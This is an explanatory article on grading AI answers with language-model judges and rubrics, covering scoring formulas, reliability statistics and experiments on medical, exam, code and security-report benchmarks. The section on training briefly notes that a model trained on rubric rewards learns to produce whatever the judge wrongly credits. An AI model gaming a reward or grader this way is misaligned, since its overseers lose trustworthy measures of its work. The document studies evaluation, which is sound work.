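# Grading AI model answers with question-specific rubrics: what rubrics add, what they miss and how they are revised

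## How an answer is graded with and without a rubric

In rubric-guided grading, one language model, the judge, scores another model's free-text answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. A generic rubric applies the same criteria to every question, while a question-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain. Large benchmarks (standard test sets) in medicine and law now use question-specific rubrics, and developers also use the resulting scores to train models. Researchers mainly study what a rubric adds to a judge's reading, what it gets wrong, and why the people who wrote it have to revise it once most models meet most of its criteria.

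### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, and it can grade code by running tests. A medical explanation or a legal memo is harder to grade because many different texts could be equally good. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer loses points for using different words. On legal summaries, ROUGE's correlation with experts' scores was only 0.13 to 0.21, according to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines mark legal writing.

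Human experts can grade answers instead, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. They had the model solution but no scheme for allotting points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale of 0 to 18.

Researchers therefore began using language models as graders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement on which of two chatbot answers people liked better, which is more subjective than whether a dose is right.

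### Five ways to grade the same two answers

Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her arthritis. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* explains that ibuprofen can erode the stomach lining and also makes clots less likely in a different way from warfarin, so taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The NHS's *taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* describes paracetamol as safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain and advises patients to check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking anything new.

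Two models reply, and both answers warn about bleeding. Answer A also names paracetamol as the usual alternative and lists warning signs such as nosebleeds and black stools. Answer B tells her to ask her prescriber but adds that ibuprofen is safe at low doses.

The simplest way to grade an answer is without a rubric. The judge reads the question, one answer and an instruction to rate it, say from 1 to 10, and returns a number, usually with a short explanation. It might give answer A an 8 and answer B a 7, although nobody has written down what an 8 requires. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

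In a rubric-free comparison, the judge reads the question and both answers, then returns a winner or a tie. This removes the need for a scale, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When the same researchers showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those models are long out of date, but it is still useful to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairs per question for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. A comparison also doesn't show whether the winning answer is good.

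A generic rubric lists qualities that should count in any answer. In the evaluation tool Ragas, as *RubriX* (2026) describes it, the user writes a description for each score level, typically 1 to 5. The judge reads the question, the answer and sometimes a reference answer, then returns the best-fitting level and written feedback. *PReMISE* (2026) also discusses reusable rubrics, which it distinguishes from answer keys for single items. A generic rubric might list accuracy, safety and clarity for the warfarin question, as it would for a question about asthma or sunburn. It wouldn't cover whether low-dose ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so the judge would have to rely on its own knowledge.

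A question-specific rubric makes that knowledge explicit. Each criterion is a statement about the answer, such as that it names paracetamol as the usual alternative, and the judge marks it as met or not met. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government re-implementation of OpenAI's medical benchmark of that name, calls the judge separately for each criterion. Each call contains the whole conversation and one criterion, and the judge returns a structured verdict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge returns true or false for each criterion, with a brief justification that cites the relevant passage.

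A judge that rates several qualities at once tends to let its impression of one affect its ratings of the others. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), therefore grades each criterion in a separate call, although this costs more. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The opposite design gives the judge the full weighted list and asks for one overall score, which Wolfe calls implicit aggregation in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. This leaves the handling of the weights to the judge, so a reader cannot check the arithmetic behind the score.

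The last arrangement adds a reference answer, an official or expert answer that serves as the standard of correctness. A reference answer can help a great deal even without criteria. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in only 3. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) uses both a reference answer and criteria on questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judge reads the question, the official answer, the criteria and the answer to be marked, then assigns each criterion one of several defined levels. In *BLUEX v2*, a model first breaks the official answer into yes-or-no criteria, and the judge works from those.

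### From verdicts to a score

An invented rubric for the warfarin question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | +5 | met | met |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | +3 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +2 | met | not met |
| Advises asking the prescriber | +2 | not met | met |
| Calls ibuprofen safe at low doses | −4 | not met | met |

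The weight is the number of points a criterion is worth. The first four rows are presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. The fifth is an absence criterion, which penalises an error, so "met" in that row means the answer contains the error and loses points.

The most common scoring rule is a weighted sum. The points that the answer earns, penalties included, go over the maximum positive points:

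$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The positive weights add up to 12. Answer A earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points and scores 10/12, or 0.83. Answer B earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points and scores 3/12, or 0.25.

The denominator excludes penalties, so a perfect answer scores exactly 1 and a bad one can score below zero. A reply that told the patient only that low doses are safe would score −4/12. Implementations differ in how they handle negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official HealthBench procedure, which keeps negative scores for single conversations and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode for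 the same benchmark that clips the score of each answer. A model that scored −4/12 on one question and 10/12 on another would average 0.25 under the first procedure and 0.42 under the second. Ravichandran and colleagues work for the vendor of a medical assistant and compare its score of 0.68 on the hardest HealthBench questions with published scores for other models, including 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used the printed pseudocode, part of that gap may come from the clipping.

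A rubric can also count one omission twice. In one worked example, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician at once to call for help and deducts 10 for not directing the clinician to emergency help. The assistant's answer left this out, so it missed the award and took the penalty, which lowered its total by 20 points.

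A weighted sum is also compensatory, meaning that strengths can offset faults. An answer to the warfarin question that met all four presence criteria but called low-dose ibuprofen safe would still get a fairly good score, 8/12, even though its advice could put someone in hospital.

Under the all-must-pass rule, an answer passes only if it meets every presence criterion and triggers no absence criterion. The rule is harsh. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model passed on 40.4% of the tasks, and five models stayed below 5%. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents working in patient records, which applies the same rule to 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total. An agent with an independent 90% chance of clearing each checkpoint would complete only about half the cases.

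Some grading rules combine a minimum threshold with partial credit. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives each case 30 criteria of equal weight. An answer earns nothing until it meets ten of them, and its credit then rises with each further criterion. The threshold is based on doctors' written answers to 285 of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of all criteria but scored only 17.8 to 32.9 out of 100 under this rule.

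The scoring rule also affects resolution, which is how far apart a judge scores answers of different quality, relative to the noise in its scores. Under the weighted sum, A and B are 0.58 apart. That gap would be enough to rank them reliably if repeated grading moved each score by 0.05, but not if it moved each by 0.5. Under all-must-pass, both answers fail and get the same score. Consistency alone is a poor test of a judge because, as Lin points out, a judge that gives every answer 0.85 is very stable but its scores are useless for telling answers apart. In Lin's experiments, much of the spread between answers' scores disappeared when the judges had neither criteria nor an official answer.

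### From exam marking to HealthBench

Rubrics come from education, where teachers have long distinguished holistic marking, which gives one grade for the whole answer, from analytic marking, which gives a separate score for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of rubrics for language models. It adds a third kind, called atomic, in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no statement, as in the warfarin rubric.

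Analytic marking helps human graders agree more closely too. On a German public-law mock exam that Nagl cites, grades for the same script spread over 5.25 points among markers without a point scheme and 2.94 points among markers with one. Markers who share a rubric still differ in how strict they are and how they read a criterion.

Early model judges in 2023 were closer to holistic grading. The judges for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, returned one overall score or preference. G-Eval, from the same year, was more analytic because it had a model reason step by step about a text using the user's criteria. Wolfe doubts that any single paper invented the model-graded rubric. Judge prompts grew more detailed, first for each task and then for each question, until they became rubrics.

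HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applied the idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Some were generated synthetically and others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation and weights from −10 to +10. A single run over the full set takes nearly 49,000 judge calls, at one per criterion.

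Real criteria from the set resemble the invented ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" (+7) and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" (−8). In the large subset used in that paper, about 30% of the criteria carried negative points. Each criterion is also labelled with the skill it tests. Completeness makes up 39% of them, accuracy 33% and communication quality 8%, so the benchmark is weighted towards whether an answer includes everything it should.

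OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. To test whether it applies the criteria as a doctor would, Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and reaches 1 when all verdicts match. The judge scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. These results are reassuring about the judge but somewhat less so about the criteria, since doctors often disagree on whether an answer meets them.

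### What the scores are for

Many evaluations use these rubrics to grade systems they weren't written for. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google's search engine and graded the AI-written summaries at the top of the results page. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Of the summaries for questions where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% made that claim. A newer set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built around clinicians' own queries. Its scoring adjusts for answer length because long answers can bias automated graders. Legal benchmarks have converged since 2025 on the same design, in which experts write a rubric for each task and a model checks answers against it.

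The other large use of rubric scores is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and is adjusted to produce more answers like those with higher rewards. A program can compute the reward for mathematics and code, and a rubric score can serve as the reward for open-ended questions. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the same weighted sum as its reward. If correctness is the rubric's only criterion, this is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit is useful in training because a model that fails every task under all-must-pass grading gets the same reward for answers that nearly passed as for those that didn't come close.

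Models also write many of the rubrics used in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a method that Wolfe describes, OpenAI models drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from reference answers. Flaws in a rubric matter more in training than in testing, because a model under training learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly credits. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the criteria during training and having the judge compare answers in pairs. On creative writing, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

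## How a question-specific rubric separates better answers from worse ones

Rubric scores are useful for testing or training a model only if the judge can distinguish finely enough between answers. That depends on how much the scores differ between answers and how noisy the marking is. Researchers often combine both into one statistic, which is easy to misread.

### Spread, noise and the intraclass correlation

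The statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which comes from psychological and educational measurement. Suppose several judges mark the same answers. The marks vary partly because the answers differ and partly because some judges are stricter than others. The rest is residual variation: a judge may be harsh on one particular answer, or mark it differently on a second reading. The version that Lin uses, ICC(2,1), is the share of the total variance that comes from the answers:

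$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

A coefficient of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and 0 means the mark depends entirely on the judge. The "2" in the name means the judges are treated as a random sample of possible judges, and the "1" means the coefficient describes a single judge's mark, not a panel's average.

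To estimate it from $n$ answers and $k$ judges, a researcher computes three mean squares. $MS_R$ reflects how far apart the answers' average marks lie, $MS_C$ how far apart the judges' averages lie, and $MS_E$ what remains after subtracting both effects. The estimated variances are $(MS_R - MS_E)/k$ for answers, $(MS_C - MS_E)/n$ for judges and $MS_E$ for the residual. Putting these into the share above and multiplying top and bottom by $nk$ gives the coefficient:

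$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{n\,(MS_R - MS_E)}{n\,(MS_R - MS_E) + k\,(MS_C - MS_E) + nk\,MS_E}$$

Here are three invented cases in which two judges mark four answers out of 100. Each cell gives both judges' marks.

| Answer | Wide spread, small disagreement | Wide spread, large disagreement | Narrow spread, small disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27, 19 | 35, 11 | 45, 37 |
| Q | 37, 45 | 29, 53 | 43, 51 |
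| R | 63, 55 | 71, 47 | 57, 49 |
| S | 73, 81 | 65, 89 | 55, 63 |
| **ICC(2,1)** | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the left-hand case, the judges differ by 8 marks on every answer, and the answers' averages range from 23 to 77. Both judges average 50, so $MS_C$ is 0. $MS_R$ is 1,080 and $MS_E$ is 42.7. The numerator is 4 × (1,080 − 42.7), or about 4,149. The denominator is 4,149 − 85 + 341, or 4,405. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.94.

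In the middle case, the disagreement triples to 24 marks and the averages stay the same. In the right-hand case, the disagreement stays at 8 marks but the averages narrow to a range of 41 to 59. The coefficient falls to 0.55 in both cases. Someone who saw only the coefficient couldn't tell whether the judges had become erratic or had started giving every answer nearly the same mark.

A constant difference in strictness also lowers this version of the ICC. If the second judge gave every answer in the left-hand case 10 fewer marks, the ranking would not change, but the coefficient would drop from 0.94 to 0.86. Lin chose this version because judges on a benchmark need to agree on the scores as well as the order.

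### Twenty-four examination questions

Lin's experiment tests a tool that turns published examinations into benchmarks. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the source documents once and extracted each question with its official answer and marking criteria. Cheaper models did the repeated grading. The 24 questions came from three Taiwanese national examinations, covered eight subjects and were worth 1 to 25 points each. They asked for short answers, essays and drawings, and the models described the drawings in words.

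GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before replying. Lin added two artificial answer sheets, one containing the official answers and one left empty. These six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

The artificial sheets are a check against judges agreeing on wrong grades. The judges gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers an average of 99.0% of full marks.

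On the six model-written sheets, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from particular judges treating particular answers differently. These shares are based on the average of three gradings, which removes some noise. With a single grading, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was still 0.922, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.815 to 0.966.

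GPT-5.6 Luna's answers earned 0.790 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.934 at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's marks stayed flat. When Lin raised the judges' effort instead, the average mark changed by only 0.001 for one model and 0.004 for the other. Higher effort did make GPT-5.6 Luna a more consistent judge. When it re-marked an identical answer, the standard deviation of its marks was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort.

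More expensive judges brought no measurable benefit. Six frontier configurations graded every sheet once, and their marks differed from the cheap panel's consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 on average. That is about as much as each cheap judge differed from the consensus of the other cheap judges (0.023 to 0.042).

Length alone does not seem to explain how the judges separated the answers. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned almost the same average score, 0.875 against 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers did tend to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the criteria is usually both longer and better. The judges also did not favor answers from their own model family.

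### When the judges have nothing to separate answers with

Lin sorted the questions into groups of six by how much marking guidance the examiners had published. In the table below, disagreement is the average gap between the highest and lowest of the six judges' marks for the same answer. Spread is the standard deviation of the answers' mean scores.

| Published guidance | ICC(2,1) | Disagreement | Spread |
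|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria, at most a reference answer | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion with two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

An ICC of 0.466 looks like a panel that can't agree. Yet the judges disagreed no more on these questions than on those with detailed criteria. The spread had collapsed instead, as in the right-hand case of the invented example. A spread of 0.043 and an ICC of 0.466 imply noise with a variance of roughly 0.002. If the answers had been 0.221 apart with the same noise, the ICC would have come out at about 0.96, very close to the 0.953 that Lin measured for multi-level criteria. (The score of 0.983 for two-level criteria means less, because a judge that can give only full marks or nothing has few ways to disagree.)

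This still compares different questions. Four of the six without published criteria were essays, and models may simply write essays of similar quality.

Lin therefore ran two ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure what changes. In both, the same judges re-marked the same answers to the twelve questions with the most detailed criteria. The first ablation removed the criteria but kept the official answer. The second removed both, so the judges saw only the question and the answer to be marked.

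| The judge sees | ICC(2,1) | Change in average score | Median spread retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

The last column covers the five questions on which the answers differed appreciably to begin with. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability or spread. The judges gave slightly higher scores and agreed slightly less on each answer; the average gap between them rose from 0.122 to 0.145.

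Removing the official answer as well made grading less reliable and raised scores. The sheet of official answers fell to 0.957 of full marks because the judges no longer always recognised a correct answer.

The damage also varied by question. A mathematics question kept 108% of its original spread and one civics question kept 102%, while the questions that a judge could check only against the official answer kept 30% to 36%. A judge can work through a mathematics problem itself and compare its result with the answer it is grading. It cannot do this when the examiners' answer depends on information that the question doesn't contain and the judge doesn't know. It then can't tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible, and gives both good marks.

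Without the official answer, a judge had to solve the question before marking it, so reasoning effort began to matter. Every judge's marks moved away from those the panel had given with full guidance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's moved further at low effort (0.143) than at high effort (0.114).

Judges without a standard also mark generously outside examinations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined twelve judge models that rated single answers without a reference, and found that most answers got high ratings because they looked good in isolation. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred answer of a pair higher than the other in 50.1% of cases and at least as high in 92.6%, so the two answers tied in more than 40% of cases.

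Lin's ablations are convincing about the direction of the effects, but they cover only twelve questions, each graded once per condition. Three of the questions are essays for which the examining boards publish no official answer, so when Lin removed the criteria, there was no official answer to keep. The examinations are all in Traditional Chinese, and the best model's average of 0.934 leaves little room to distinguish between good answers.

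No rubric separated the six models' essays. Their scores stayed within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. Either the essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell good prose from mediocre prose.

Lin had no human markers to settle that. The results show that the judges were consistent and got the obvious cases right, but not that an examiner would have given the same marks. A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, although each panel's average was reliable.

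### General and specific criteria for medical answers

Medical questions rarely have an official answer, so the criteria themselves must state what a good answer contains. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used part of HealthBench to test how specific those criteria need to be. Qwen models of several sizes graded a good and a bad answer to each question, and a model was right if it scored the good answer higher.

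The judges worked under four conditions:

- no rubric, with a single overall score;
- five fixed criteria for every question: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following;
- 37 more detailed criteria that many questions share;
- the criteria that physicians had written for that particular question.

In the three conditions with a rubric, the judge assessed one criterion per call, and the answer's score was the sum of the points it earned.

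Physicians wrote the good answers. To make the bad ones, Dhole gave the model Qwen3-30B the same question with criteria from other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to write an answer that met those criteria. For a question about complications in labour, for example, the model might have had to meet criteria for a question about sleep.

The query-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also beat grading without a rubric. Coarser criteria were less accurate largely because judges often marked them as met by both answers, which produced ties.

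However, the way Dhole made the bad answers favours specific criteria. A reply aimed at the wrong requirements can still be fluent, polite and accurate, so it may pass a general check for accuracy or clarity while missing most of what the physicians wanted. Two relevant answers of different quality would be harder to separate, and the advantage could be much smaller. Part of the gain may also come from fewer ties, because a total over ten or so weighted criteria can take many more values than one overall rating.

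A rubric written for one question can still be generic. Dhole also had Qwen3-14B write rubrics and compared them with the physicians' versions. In one case, the patient was in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' criteria included what to do if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby: raise the hips and don't push the cord back in. To meet the model's criteria, an answer had to recommend a quick transfer and not play down the urgency. That is sound advice, but many mediocre answers would include it.

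Dhole then scored physicians' answers with both kinds of rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426, and it rose to 0.545 when the model was first given the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that coarse criteria gave answers indistinguishably high scores, and they added stricter criteria based on what set the best answers apart.

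### Specific rubrics for student code

The clearest comparison with human marks comes from programming courses. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) collected 230 student submissions in Java. Eighty came from a university exam in object-oriented programming, where students filled in seven parts of a prepared template. The other 150 were solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website, three correct and three faulty for each problem. Two final-year students marked every submission together, using question-specific rubrics.

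For the main comparison, a group of language models graded the same code with a generic rubric or with the question-specific one, and combined their marks by majority vote. The researchers also ran an existing method, CodeJudge, which uses no rubric. They measured agreement with the human marks and added a measure they call leniency:

$$l_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{E}_i - \hat{B}_i\right)$$

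Here $\hat{E}_i$ is the judge's mark for submission $i$ and $\hat{B}_i$ the human mark, both as fractions of full marks, and $N$ is the number of submissions. A judge that gave full marks wherever people gave zero would score 1, and the reverse would score −1. A value near 0 means the judge is about as strict as people on average, though the judge could still mis-mark individual submissions.

| Submissions | Rubric | Correlation with human marks | ICC(2,1) with human marks | Leniency |
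|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | None (CodeJudge) | 0.423 | 0.272 | −0.315 |
| Algorithms | Generic | 0.562 | 0.525 | −0.098 |
| Algorithms | Question-specific | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.005 |
| Examination | None (CodeJudge) | 0.717 | 0.541 | −0.233 |
| Examination | Generic | 0.904 | 0.882 | −0.071 |
| Examination | Question-specific | 0.900 | 0.880 | −0.067 |

The specific rubric helped a great deal on the algorithm problems but made no difference on the examination. Pathak and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to the model solution, which the judges saw in both conditions. Students who fill in a template write code that resembles the model solution, so a judge can compare the two directly.

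Algorithm problems have several good solutions. To check whether two words are anagrams, a student can count the letters in each or sort both words and compare them. A model solution shows only one method, but the specific rubric listed the steps and marks for each method separately. The judges first identified which method the student had used.

Some of this agreement arose because the human markers had used the same rubrics. That can't fully explain it, because the human markers had also used the same rubrics for the examination, where the specific rubric brought no gain.

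Judges also marked differently depending on whether they saw the criteria together or one at a time. On the examination, an OpenAI model that saw the whole rubric at once had a leniency of 0.082. When it saw one criterion per call, its leniency was −0.329, or about 11.5 marks out of 35, despite a prompt to mark liberally. Its ICC with human marks was then 0.378. A variant of the coefficient that ignores constant differences in strictness gave 0.679, so much of the disagreement came from uniformly harsher marking, which matters less for ranking. On this evidence, grading each criterion in a separate call can make a judge too literal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

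### What the reference answer and the criteria each contribute

A rubric gives the judge knowledge it would otherwise have to supply itself. An examiner, a physician or a stronger model has already worked out what a good answer contains, so the judge only has to look for it. That is why cheap judges matched expensive ones in Lin's main experiment, and why scores stayed spread out without guidance on questions the judge could solve itself.

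The reference answer mostly shows the judge what is correct. It also makes different judges' verdicts more alike, even on questions with no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), giving eleven open-source judges a reference raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. One reference provided most of the benefit. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% when the judges voted using five.

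A single reference can also mislead a judge, as the algorithm problems suggest. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges with only a reference gave low scores to correct answers that the reference had left out. A list of criteria can fill this gap by including the acceptable alternatives, defining what earns partial credit and specifying which omissions matter.

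Criteria that separate better answers from worse ones can be useful even when the grader also has a model solution. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini mark students' answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, always with a model solution in the prompt. On two sets of statistics questions, adding a rubric improved accuracy by about 10% and 8%, more than adding graded sample answers did. One of these rubrics required the student to name or paraphrase a suitable statistical procedure, listed several that would count, and gave partial credit for naming an unsuitable one.

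On a third set, from American schools, the rubric prompt tied for the lowest accuracy of the prompts tried. Its criteria used phrases such as "too general" and "too simplistic", which a judge can interpret in almost any way. A rubric attached to one question can therefore still be generic, and in some settings a rubric lowers accuracy. When *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed essay rubric with a generic one, agreement with human scores on one essay task fell from 0.638 to 0.561, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

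The gains that Wei and colleagues report seem to contradict Lin's finding that the criteria were redundant. One possible reason is that Lin's criteria added little to the official answers, while the statistics rubrics set out alternatives and partial credit that a model solution doesn't show. Another is that Lin's judges were much stronger and could work out from the official answer what deserved partial credit. No experiment here shows which explanation is right.

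Lin's result doesn't mean that a benchmark like HealthBench could drop its criteria. A HealthBench criterion such as "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" contains the medical fact itself. The prompt includes no official answer, so removing the criteria would leave the judge in the same position as Lin's judges when they had neither criteria nor an official answer.

Judges also don't always use the knowledge they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one and having judges grade answers that matched either version.

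*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that grading became much less reliable across a broad range of judge models because the judges fell back on what they had learned in training. Changing the prompt did not fix this. So if medical guidance changed after a judge was trained, an up-to-date rubric might not be enough to make the judge grade by the new standard.

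## When a rubric helps and when grading without one is better

A rubric can make grading worse if it asks for things the task never required, because the judge then fails good answers that lack them. But without a rubric, judges tend to pass answers that leave out something important. Several experiments have measured both errors on the same answers, and their results show roughly when a rubric is worth using.

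### Security reports with planted flaws

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented 12 cloud computing systems and had judges grade reports on their security. For each report, the judge first saw an inventory of facts about the system. In one inventory, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the company keeps no log of who does. A correct report names both problems. A flawed one misses a problem, makes one up, places one on the wrong resource or exaggerates the damage. The researchers had planted every flaw, so they knew that 24 of the 72 reports should pass and 48 should fail.

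One rubric had six hand-written criteria per system, and another had twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the inventory. A report passed only if it met every criterion. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, 95.8% of correct reports passed under the hand-written criteria and 4.2% under the generated ones. Every flawed report failed under both rubrics. The pass rates for correct reports changed little with Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 as the judge, ranging across all three judges from 95.8% to 100% under the hand-written criteria and from 0% to 4.2% under the generated ones.

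Nearly every generated criterion that failed a correct report required something that the task did not. For example, one criterion was "does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?", although the reports only had to describe problems.

Without a rubric, the judges made the opposite mistake. All three passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that had missed a problem: Sonnet passed all of them, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. The inventory in the prompt gave the judges the facts they needed, but nobody had told them to check for completeness. An official answer would have shown them what a report should contain, but an inventory mixes important facts with trivial ones.

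The length of the rubric doesn't explain the difference in strictness. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two of the hand-written criteria, 74.0% with four and all of them with six, and it passed 95.8% of correct reports each time. With the four criteria that Opus ranked as most important of its twelve, the judge passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

The choice of judge model did matter when the rubric was vague. Asgari and colleagues also tried a generic scale from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, which left each model to apply its own standard for a 5. When a report needed top marks to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

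The hand-written rubric was written with the planted problems in mind, an advantage most rubrics lack. The three judges also come from one company, and models from different developers might agree less. Even so, a gap of more than 90 points between two rubrics is too large for either limitation to explain.

### The same comparison on human labels

The researchers repeated the test on two public, human-labelled datasets. RAGTruth contains summaries of news articles and answers based on retrieved passages, and its annotators marked unsupported claims. SummEdits contains summaries, here of conversations and meetings, that people judged consistent or inconsistent with the original. Opus wrote ten generic criteria for each dataset, again ranked by importance, and Sonnet graded with the first three, the first six or all ten.

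| Grading | RAGTruth: faithful answers passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful answers caught | SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 criteria | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 criteria | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 criteria | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On RAGTruth, grading with ten criteria instead of no rubric caught 7 more of every hundred unfaithful answers but failed 39 more of every hundred faithful ones, a trade-off few people would want. Three criteria did about as well as no rubric if both kinds of error matter equally. On SummEdits, using ten criteria raised the share of bad summaries caught by 8 percentage points but lowered the share of good ones passed by about 14. That might be acceptable to someone who checks summaries before publication and can easily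 review the rejects.

One criterion caused much of the grading error on RAGTruth. It prohibited conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports, and 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it, depending on the run. An answer that draws on several passages usually has to combine them, and the human annotators had accepted such combinations.

When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers instead of 41.2%. Reading the criteria together allowed it to accept a borderline inference. The pass rate for the generated criteria on the security reports stayed at 4.2% in the paragraph format, probably because a missing recommendation is not a borderline case.

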